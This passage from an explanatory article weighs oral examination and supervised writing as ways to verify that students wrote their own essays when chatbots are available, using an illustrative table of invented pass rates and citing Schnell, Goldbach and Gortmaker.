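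The limit on detectors also applies here, except that the examiner chooses what to ask. The total variation distance between the answers of the two kinds of respondent depends on the line of questioning, and the best examiner picks the line that makes this distance largest.

An examiner who can choose each question after hearing the last answer can still use a fixed list, so the best test of this kind is at least as good as the best fixed test, and often much better. Schnell suggests asking students in class why they chose a particular example, where a quotation came from, or whether their argument still holds under a new assumption.

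Here is an example with invented figures. An instructor asks ten questions about an essay, and a student passes by answering at least eight well:

| Student | Chance of answering each question well | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the essay | 95% | 99% |
| Wrote the essay but is very nervous | 85% | 82% |
| Only read the essay | 70% | 38% |

A student who had only read the essay would probably fail, and an examiner who kept returning to the weakest answers could do better than the table suggests. But nearly a fifth of the nervous writers would fail too. Schnell also lists time pressure, verbal fluency and unfamiliarity with the format as reasons someone might do badly. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay thoroughly can pass, because the questions test whether the student understands the argument, not whether the student wrote it.

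Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, argues that universities should assess how students develop and defend their work. He spent a decade building plagiarism detectors, which could identify the copied source and its date, and sees no equivalent proof for AI text. He cites research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement, sometimes in minutes. The research surveyed opinion and did not measure how many students do this.

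The main obstacle to oral exams is time. Gortmaker thinks they may work only for instructors with lighter teaching loads. Examining his 70 students for 20 minutes each would take more than 23 hours for a single essay. The examiner also has to be in the room, or at least able to see that nobody is helping the student. Journal referees already question authors in writing, but an author can have a chatbot write the replies.

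Supervised writing takes less of the instructor's time, because one person can watch a whole class. It is also the only method here that directly establishes who chose the words, provided the supervisor keeps phones and chatbots out. Gortmaker objects that it takes away students' time for discussion and their chance to revise, which is much of what advanced writing courses teach. It measures what someone can write in an hour, which may be much worse than a slow, careful writer's usual work.

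An hour of supervised writing also produces a sample that certainly came from the student, which authorship verification usually lacks. The instructor can compare it with essays written at home, although a first draft written under time pressure may differ a good deal from a paper the same student revised over two weeks.
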